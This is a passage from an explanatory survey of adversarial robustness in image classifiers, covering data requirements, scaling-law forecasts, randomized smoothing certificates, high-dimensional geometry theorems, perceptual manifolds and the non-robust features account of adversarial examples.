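Every record since 2019 has used extra images, and there is a theoretical reason to expect them to help. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it classified nearly all attacked training images correctly, so it had solved the min-max problem for those images. But it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

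Schmidt and colleagues showed that this can happen even in a very simple task. Each example is a list of d numbers. In one class the numbers scatter around a fixed pattern θ, and in the other they scatter around −θ. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, while the noise on each number grows in proportion to d^¼, so for large d it swamps any single entry. Even so, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. For an L∞ budget ε that is not too small, robust classification needs a number of examples n in the range

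c₁ · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method can do noticeably better than a robust error rate of one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer.

The gap can be seen in a classifier that uses its one training example as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in a new example, so the errors largely cancel in the sum over d numbers, while the small contributions from θ add up. An FGSM perturbation avoids this cancellation because it follows the sign of every weight, noise included. To resist the perturbation, the learner has to average enough examples to shrink the noise in each weight, and the number needed grows with √d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, though this doesn't predict how many photographs a real network needs,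 because the constants and the data differ.

The type of data also matters. When every input value is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding removes any small perturbation. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer gave nearly the best known robustness at ε = 0.1. Rounding helps much less with ordinary photographs, which contain many intermediate values that a small change can push across a rounding threshold. This may be one reason early successes on MNIST did not carry over to CIFAR-10.

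The lower limit holds for every learning method, whether or not anyone can read the resulting classifier. In this task, adversarial examples result from too little training data, not from any special property of deep networks. That makes it harder to argue that whatever makes networks unreadable is also the only source of their vulnerability. The result doesn't show how much of the weakness of real image classifiers comes from a shortage of data.

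More data did help in practice. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) built on the theorem by adding images without human labels to the training data, and its network set the 2019 record in the table. Later record-setting networks were trained with artificial images from generative models, which can produce almost any number of them.

### How far scale can go

If a shortage of data and computation were the whole problem, enough of both should solve it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, using a ten-step attack that made each update about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from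 the size of the network and of the data set. With perfect synthetic images, one of these becomes

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The last, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For imperfect images, Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality.

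The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, about a point higher than that model. A larger run then produced the record of 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. They also put human performance at about 90%. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips, whereas training on 300 million synthetic images had taken more than 10²¹ operations. The forecast assumes current training methods and extrapolates over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so a better algorithm or architecture could change it.

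To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each attacked image, and the people then did the same for the originals. On average, the people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions. If the people and GPT-4 had classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46% and 85.31%, respectively.

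Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images to be invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants named it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and some of these images clearly showed an object of the wrong class. If people no longer recognise an altered picture of a horse as a horse, its correct label has changed and it isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, but the usual benchmark still counts it as the network's error.

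When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. So the benchmark overstates the remaining problem, but the network is still about 17 points below the human estimate.

The study is small, and its participants were members of the research team. The forecast limit and the human score are both near 90%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human score depends on which images fooled this particular network. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different images. The attacks targeted the network rather than the people, so the 90.46% score measures how often the right object was still visible, not how robust human vision is.

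Little has changed on CIFAR-10 since then. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. This could mean the method has reached its limit, or that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision". Language models seem to present the same difficulty, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite researchers who doubted in 2023 and 2024 that making such models robust to attack was practical.

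### Guarantees that need no explanation

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer for a particular image. Exact certification methods check the network's own calculations, but by 2019 they had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that applies to classifiers of any size.

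Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the label f gives, and repeats this many times. The answer of g is the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that f returns this label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the next most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

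R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Suppose σ = 0.25 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. R is therefore 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32, and no perturbation shorter than this can change g's output to "dog".

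The proof uses the worst classifier that f could be. Moving the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Because the cloud is wide, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies labelled "panda" can't change much. With two classes, the share falls fastest if f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. In that case, the share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.32 in the example.

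Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling, using a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. The certificate then holds with a probability that the user can set arbitrarily close to 1, though a higher probability requires more samples.

A radius of 0.32 is small, because a change of this size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by only a fifth of a brightness step. By comparison, an L∞ budget of 4/255 on the same image allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 6. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides the image's content and makes f less accurate.

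The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show this trade-off. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of unaltered images, and both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3.0, the best setting was σ = 1.0, and these figures fell to 44% and 12%.

These figures date from 2019 and are not current records. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under attack, not their provable accuracy, but its April 2026 list for CIFAR-10 includes one model, published in 2020, with a guarantee at 8/255. Its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

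Smoothing counts against the strict form of the missing-diagnosis reading. The theorem makes no assumptions about f and uses only the labels that f gives to noisy images, so the guarantee is equally valid for a readable linear model and a network that nobody can interpret. Adversarial training also counts against the strict form, because it improves robustness without identifying a cause. But neither method solves the problem completely, so it is still possible that going much further requires an explanation, which is a weaker form of the reading.

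Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method that knows only p_A and p_B can guarantee a larger radius than theirs. For any perturbation longer than that radius, there is a classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed answer changes. A larger guarantee for the same noise and probabilities therefore requires more information about f, which an account of what the network computes might provide.

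## Explanations from high-dimensional geometry

Some theorems about input spaces with thousands of dimensions suggest that no defence can remove adversarial examples completely. They hold for any classifier, but only on certain kinds of data. If photographs were data of that kind, a network would be easy to fool whether or not anyone could interpret it.

### Concentration of measure

The measure of a region is the share of a space, or of a probability distribution, that the region contains. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region whose measure is at least one half. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

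The simplest example is the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from a centre. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.58 on an ordinary globe, where n = 3, and 0.045 when n = 500. Whichever direction we call north, a point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. In 500 dimensions, about 99.8% of the surface therefore lies within 0.14 of the equator, and almost every point in the northern hemisphere is a short step from the southern one.

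By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a round cap has the fewest points close to it among all regions of a given size. A calculation for caps therefore gives the worst case for an attacker trying to reach a region of any shape.

### Few errors, but close to every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task. Each input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. The points are spread evenly over each sphere. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and suppose that μ is at most one half. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance d from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error can't be much larger than

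d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in randomized smoothing. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier.

Suppose that n = 500 and the classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the sphere. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09 and √500 is 22.4, so the nearest error is on average about 0.14 away. It is this close because a cap containing 0.1% of the surface starts only 0.14 above the equator, and a typical point lies close to the equator. Two random points, by contrast, are about √2 = 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 0.1% of the surface would be about 1.3 away on average. Doubling the average distance for n = 500 from 0.14 to 0.28 would mean cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to about three in ten billion.

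Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points with n = 500, and it made no errors on 20 million new random points. They then ran PGD but kept each altered point on its original sphere so that its correct label could not change. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. When n was below 100, it found none. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the nearest errors were about as far away as the formula allows, so the only way left to make these networks much more robust was to reduce their error rate.

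One of the three designs is completely readable. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution. With a million examples, 325 of the coefficients fell outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰, because the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out for a typical point. An attacker moves the point along directions where they don't cancel. The coefficients show every vulnerable direction, and more data fully repairs the network. But readability did not protect the network when Gilmer and colleagues started it from perfect coefficients and continued training. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while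 the worst-case loss rose.

The formula limits only classifiers that make errors, and a classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 would make none. Image classifiers do make errors, but they seem to be far from the geometric limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST that had an error rate of 0.7%, and its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. They also constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. So at a similar error rate, the network's nearest errors could have been about five times as far away. Paiton and colleagues found that on real images the training method affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than test accuracy did, which suggests that the error rate doesn't fix the distance.

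### A theorem for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier makes errors. Their first theorem assumes that each class is spread over the unit sphere in n dimensions with some density, and that the classifier gives every point exactly one label. Choose a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. Let V be the highest density of that class, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. A class spread evenly over half of the sphere has V = 2. Then, with probability at least

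1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within distance ε, measured along the surface, of a point with a different label.

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality. Points with other labels cover at least half of the sphere, so only a tiny share of the sphere, at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2), lies more than ε away from them. Only points in this share are safe from perturbations of size ε. Because the class is nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform distribution, the fraction of the class that is safe is at most V times this bound.

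With n = 500, ε = 0.14 and V = 2, at least 99% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable. If the class fills only 1/200 of the sphere (V = 200), the guarantee drops to 6%. For a slightly smaller class, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

The theorem also covers perfect classifiers, but only because it counts every nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example. For a perfect classifier, that point's correct label is different too, so the point isn't adversarial in the strict sense. The choice of norm also matters. A similar theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, is informative for L2 attacks but guarantees very little for the L∞ attacks that most benchmarks use.

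### Why photographs may escape the theorems

The main objection is that natural images occupy a small, highly structured part of the space of pixel values. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and almost every image made of independent random pixels looks like static. The density of a class of photographs is therefore enormous where it isn't zero, and the guarantee is empty when V is large enough.

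Shafahi and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested the effect of dimension alone. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that if each block is b pixels wide, the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. The L2 length of the image grows by the same factor, so the limit stays the same relative to the image. Classifiers with ordinary training became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so that extra weakness came from training, not from geometry. Tanay and Griffin had found similar evidence for linear classifiers using enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the variety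 of images within a class matters more than the number of pixels.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated. A class is concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most C · exp(−nε), where C is a constant and ε is the L2 budget. Despite the name, this is different from concentration of measure. An image is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and in high dimensions this interior makes up a tiny fraction of the region's volume. Reducing the radius of a 500-dimensional ball by a tenth, for example, leaves about 10⁻²³ of its volume.

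Two classes could concentrate in the same small region, so Pal and colleagues added a condition on separation. If each class has its own small region, and almost none of its images lie within 2ε of another class's region, then a robust classifier exists. It gives each region's label to everything within ε of that region. In their example, one class clusters so tightly around a point on the sphere that its V is infinite. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues therefore guarantees nothing in this case, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly.

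Pal and colleagues cite human vision, which is quite robust on the same task, as evidence that natural images meet these conditions. Their theorem doesn't contradict the earlier ones, which apply to data that are spread out. It proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for finding one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as "a warning about geometry", not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

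Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the volume that real image classes occupy. For each class, they found the smallest box that contained all its images and was aligned with the directions in which the images varied most. They then calculated λ by taking the negative logarithm of the box's volume and dividing it by the number of pixel values. A constant λ would mean that the volume shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ rose from an average of 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially.

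At these resolutions, the theorem can guarantee anything only if π times the mean squared change per pixel value is roughly as large as λ. Typical attacks make a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ or less, which is short of that by a factor of more than a thousand. The boxes may be too small, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, but an error that large seems unlikely. The measurement also does not show that photographs are safe from attack, because it covers the size of the classes and not the separation between them, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to measure on real images.

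### Input dimension in practice

Since the theorems were inconclusive for photographs, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran an experiment on three image collections: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of values changed. They trained four network designs, each with no defence or one of three defences, on every collection at every size, which gave 192 networks. For each network, they used a PGD-style attack to find the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

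The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, converted to a root-mean-square change in brightness on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | about 15-fold |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | about 6-fold |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | about 23-fold |

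The trend also held for individual designs and defences, with a few exceptions between neighbouring resolutions. Higher resolution clearly made these networks easier to fool with small changes per pixel. The L2 length of the perturbation still grew, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. If resolution had no effect, as in the limit for enlarged MNIST digits, the length would have grown 6.25-fold. If an attack needed the same L2 length at every resolution, as the theorem for evenly spread images would suggest, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. The results lie between these two cases.

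Forcing a particular wrong label, chosen in advance, took relatively little extra change to the image. At 64 by 64 pixels, a targeted attack needed a mean squared change about 3.5 to 3.8 times as large as an untargeted one. By 400 by 400 pixels, the ratio had fallen to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food, though for AI-generated pictures it had risen slightly, to 3.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that the extra change needed disappears as dimension grows, assuming that class densities stay bounded and that every label covers at least a fixed share of the space. Their measurements indicate that real images violate the assumption of bounded densities.

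They leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks. A shortage of training data could explain part of the effect, because the number of training images was the same at every resolution. In the simple task that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension.

### Networks with random weights

Other theorems concern the network and make no assumption about how the data are spread. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks that have not been trained. Convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

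Their theorem concerns a network that chooses between two labels by the sign of its output. The weights are random, drawn from a standard distribution for starting training. The number of layers is fixed, the width can't increase too much from one layer to the next, and the units' non-linear function must be smooth. This excludes the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, but allows smoothed versions of it. For any input whose values are between -1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded L2 length then changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of input values. If most of those values aren't close to zero, the input's length grows with the square root of their number, so the step becomes relatively smaller as images get larger. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the step is on the order of 1/388 of the input's length,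 times a constant that depends on the network's design.

The proof makes the linearity argument precise. With high probability, the output is at most a constant a in absolute value, and the gradient's length is at least a constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3. Moving that far against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes.

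The earlier paper *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) did not limit the layers' widths, but it proved only that larger adversarial perturbations exist and gave no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem is close to the best possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of about the relative size in their theorem.

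Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so a weakness they share can't depend on anything particular in the training data or on learned features that are hard to read. However, a random network isn't accurate to begin with, and the theorem establishes only that its output is sensitive. Training changes the weights a great deal and could reduce or increase that sensitivity. The theorems about trained networks that the 2025 paper cites cover only networks with two layers.

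### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is to blame, but they mean the dimension of something else. The number of pixels is fixed, and natural images vary in relatively few ways. What matters, they argue, is the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the perceptual manifold of that class. For a class c and images with D pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

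PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ such that p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. The set contains any photographs of cats that the network is sure about, along with anything else that it is equally sure is a cat.

To sample from this set, Salvatore and colleagues start with an image whose pixel values are random and independent. They repeatedly take a gradient step that raises the logarithm of p(c | x), then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9 and keep the final image. The procedure resembles a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

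They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variance of the samples along each of D perpendicular directions, λ₁ to λ_D (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix):

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If three directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, since one direction dominates. The other method, two-nearest-neighbour estimation, divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that this number exceeds r is r⁻ᵈ. It exceeds 1.1 for 83% of points in two dimensions but only 15% in twenty, so the method can estimate d from the spread of these numbers. In high dimensions it needs an impossible number of samples and underestimates d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower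 bounds.

Salvatore and colleagues first examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy. The participation ratio of its perceptual manifolds was about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, and the nearest-neighbour estimate of their dimension was at least 500. For CIFAR-10 photographs in the same classes, the two figures were about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network is confident about exponentially many images that people would not recognise, a mismatch they call "exponential misalignment".

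CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave similar results. The perceptual manifold here was the set of images that scored at least 0.6 against a caption, and its participation ratio was over 135,000. The ratio was about the same for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". But real photographs usually score only about 0.3 against such captions, so this set leaves out nearly all the images the caption is meant to describe.

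### From dimension to distance

If a perceptual manifold fills most of the space, any image should be close to it, including a photograph of something else. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the manifold is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

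(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. Two random CIFAR-10-sized images are therefore 3,072/6 = 512 apart in squared distance. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes 1/6, which gives the first term. The second term is the distance that remains in the ellipsoid's own directions if it isn't wide enough to reach the image.

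In their example, they chose radii from 6 to 30 so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid has about the same volume as they estimate for the ordinary network's manifold. The squared distance is then about 509 to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and about 262 to a 1,500-dimensional one. For the full 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50, while the formula with these radii gives about 11. With either figure, the distance falls sharply as the dimension rises.

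They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As expected, networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them for that. In the most robust networks the participation ratio was about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. Manifolds of lower dimension were also farther from random images. Gradient ascent travelled a squared distance close to zero to reach the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern and were slightly shorter. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet.

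Most of the sampled images look like noise. The table shows the exceptions among the four networks whose samples Salvatore and colleagues discuss in most detail.

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio of these classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | – |
| 43.21% | none | – |
| 60.04% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

Recognisable samples thus appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of highly robust networks. These networks are also known for gradients that look meaningful to people. Even in the most robust networks, the directions in which the samples varied most matched those of real photographs only slightly better than random directions would.

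### Whether dimension is the cause

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until their perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts. The comparison of 18 networks shows only a correlation, so it can't establish this. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without the first causing the second. Higher robust accuracy also doesn't always come with lower dimension. In the network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio for frogs was still 3,016, almost the same as in a network with no robustness.

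The sampling method raises a more basic problem. An ordinary network is so easy to push towards any label that gradient ascent barely changes the starting noise, so the "sample" is almost the same noise image. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, close to the 3,060 that Salvatore and colleagues measured. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 131,000, also close to the measured value. For a robust network, gradient ascent has to change the image much more, and the samples take on whatever structure the gradients have. The measured dimension may therefore mostly reflect how much an attack has to change an image. If so, it correlates with robust accuracy because both measure vulnerability to attack, and the correlation doesn't explain that vulnerability.

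The fixed threshold of 0.9 could exaggerate the difference between networks. When ordinary networks classify a photograph correctly, they often give their answer a probability of 0.95 or more, while robust networks typically give 0.6 to 0.7. Images that reach 0.9 in a robust network are therefore unusually extreme, so they take longer to reach and may look more like the class. Gradient ascent never reached the threshold for two combinations of network and class, one of which was horses in the record-holding network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

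The word "dimension" is also misleading here. A network's output changes continuously with the pixel values, so any sufficiently small change to an image inside a perceptual manifold leaves it inside. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or not. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions. People also still recognise a cat after a slight change to any of the pixels, so the set of all images that people would call cats has 3,072 dimensions too. The figures of 10 and 20 describe a collection of photographs, not all the images a person would recognise.

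Even in the ellipsoid model, distance depends on width as much as on dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 would still have a squared distance of about 467 from a random image. A set that is wide in nearly every direction is, almost by definition, close to any image.

A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, without showing them attacked images, and then measure their robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that training could reduce the dimension, but none of their 18 networks was trained for this purpose.

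The closeness of these sets to every image would also not explain why adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a perturbation that reaches one network's "dog" region would be unlikely to reach another's by chance. Such transfer suggests that separately trained networks respond to the same patterns in the data.

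## Predictive patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that perturbations transfer between separately trained networks because the networks learn the same real patterns in the data. On this account, photographs of dogs and frogs differ in ways that people don't notice. A network trained only for accuracy uses those differences along with ears and tails, and an attack succeeds because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them.

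### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an input x into a number. It need not correspond to anything inside a network. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, and write the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is predictive, or "useful" in their terms, if it correlates with the label:

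E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is predictive, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose we take two independent measurements of an image, A and B. A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either one alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and after rescaling both have a correlation of 0.71 with the label. A is robust because an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can lower its correlation only to 0.57. B is not robust, since the same budget can move its average from +0.1 to −0.1 and its correlation from 0.71 to −0.71.

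The most accurate classifier for this task adds A to ten times B. It is right 92% of the time, but only about 50% under attack. A classifier that uses A alone is right 84% of the time and 79% under attack. Ordinary training favours the first classifier because its loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed tasks of this type, in which each class follows a bell curve, and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker is limited by the size of the change to the input, while the classifier in effect measures each change against how much the data normally vary in that direction. Tanay and Griffin had also traced the weakness to directions where the data vary little, but they attributed the classifier's reliance on those directions to overfitting, whereas B carries real information about the class.

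### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images in which only non-robust features pointed to the right answer. They used PGD to alter each training image so that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to the next class in the list, calling a cat a deer and a dog a frog. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. They then relabeled each image with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the images look like ordinary photographs with consistently wrong labels, such as "deer" for every cat.

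They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 43.7% of the photographs correctly, while guessing would give 10%. It gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, to only 16.2%. If it had learned from what people see, it would have labeled nearly every cat a deer and scored close to 0%. So the perturbations towards "deer" must contain something that real photographs of deer also contain, and the network relied on it more than on the visible cats.

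In another version, Ilyas and colleagues picked each new label at random, so the visible content no longer indicated any particular label. A network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones. The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on a newer set of test photographs, scoring 44% and 55%, so the result doesn't depend on one much-used test set.

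Ilyas and colleagues repeated the shifted-label experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. These perturbations rarely change that network's prediction, so they should add few non-robust features. This time the new network learned the features that people see. It gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the photographs and the correct label to only 5.8%.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images. For each image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last hidden layer of a robust network. They gave the adjusted image x's label. Because the starting image was random, features that the robust network doesn't use should be unrelated to the labels. They built a comparison set the same way, using an ordinary network. The table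 gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the set built from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the set built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

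Changing only the training images therefore gave a network considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. The same was true when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the set. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability is partly a property of the data. However, their method still depends on adversarial training, because they needed an adversarially trained network to decide what to remove from the images.

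### How shared features would produce transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained on separate samples will tend to learn the same ones. A perturbation that reverses one of these features will mislead every network that uses it. This would explain why, in 2013, perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues similarly interpret universal perturbations as patterns that belong to a class and people don't recognise.

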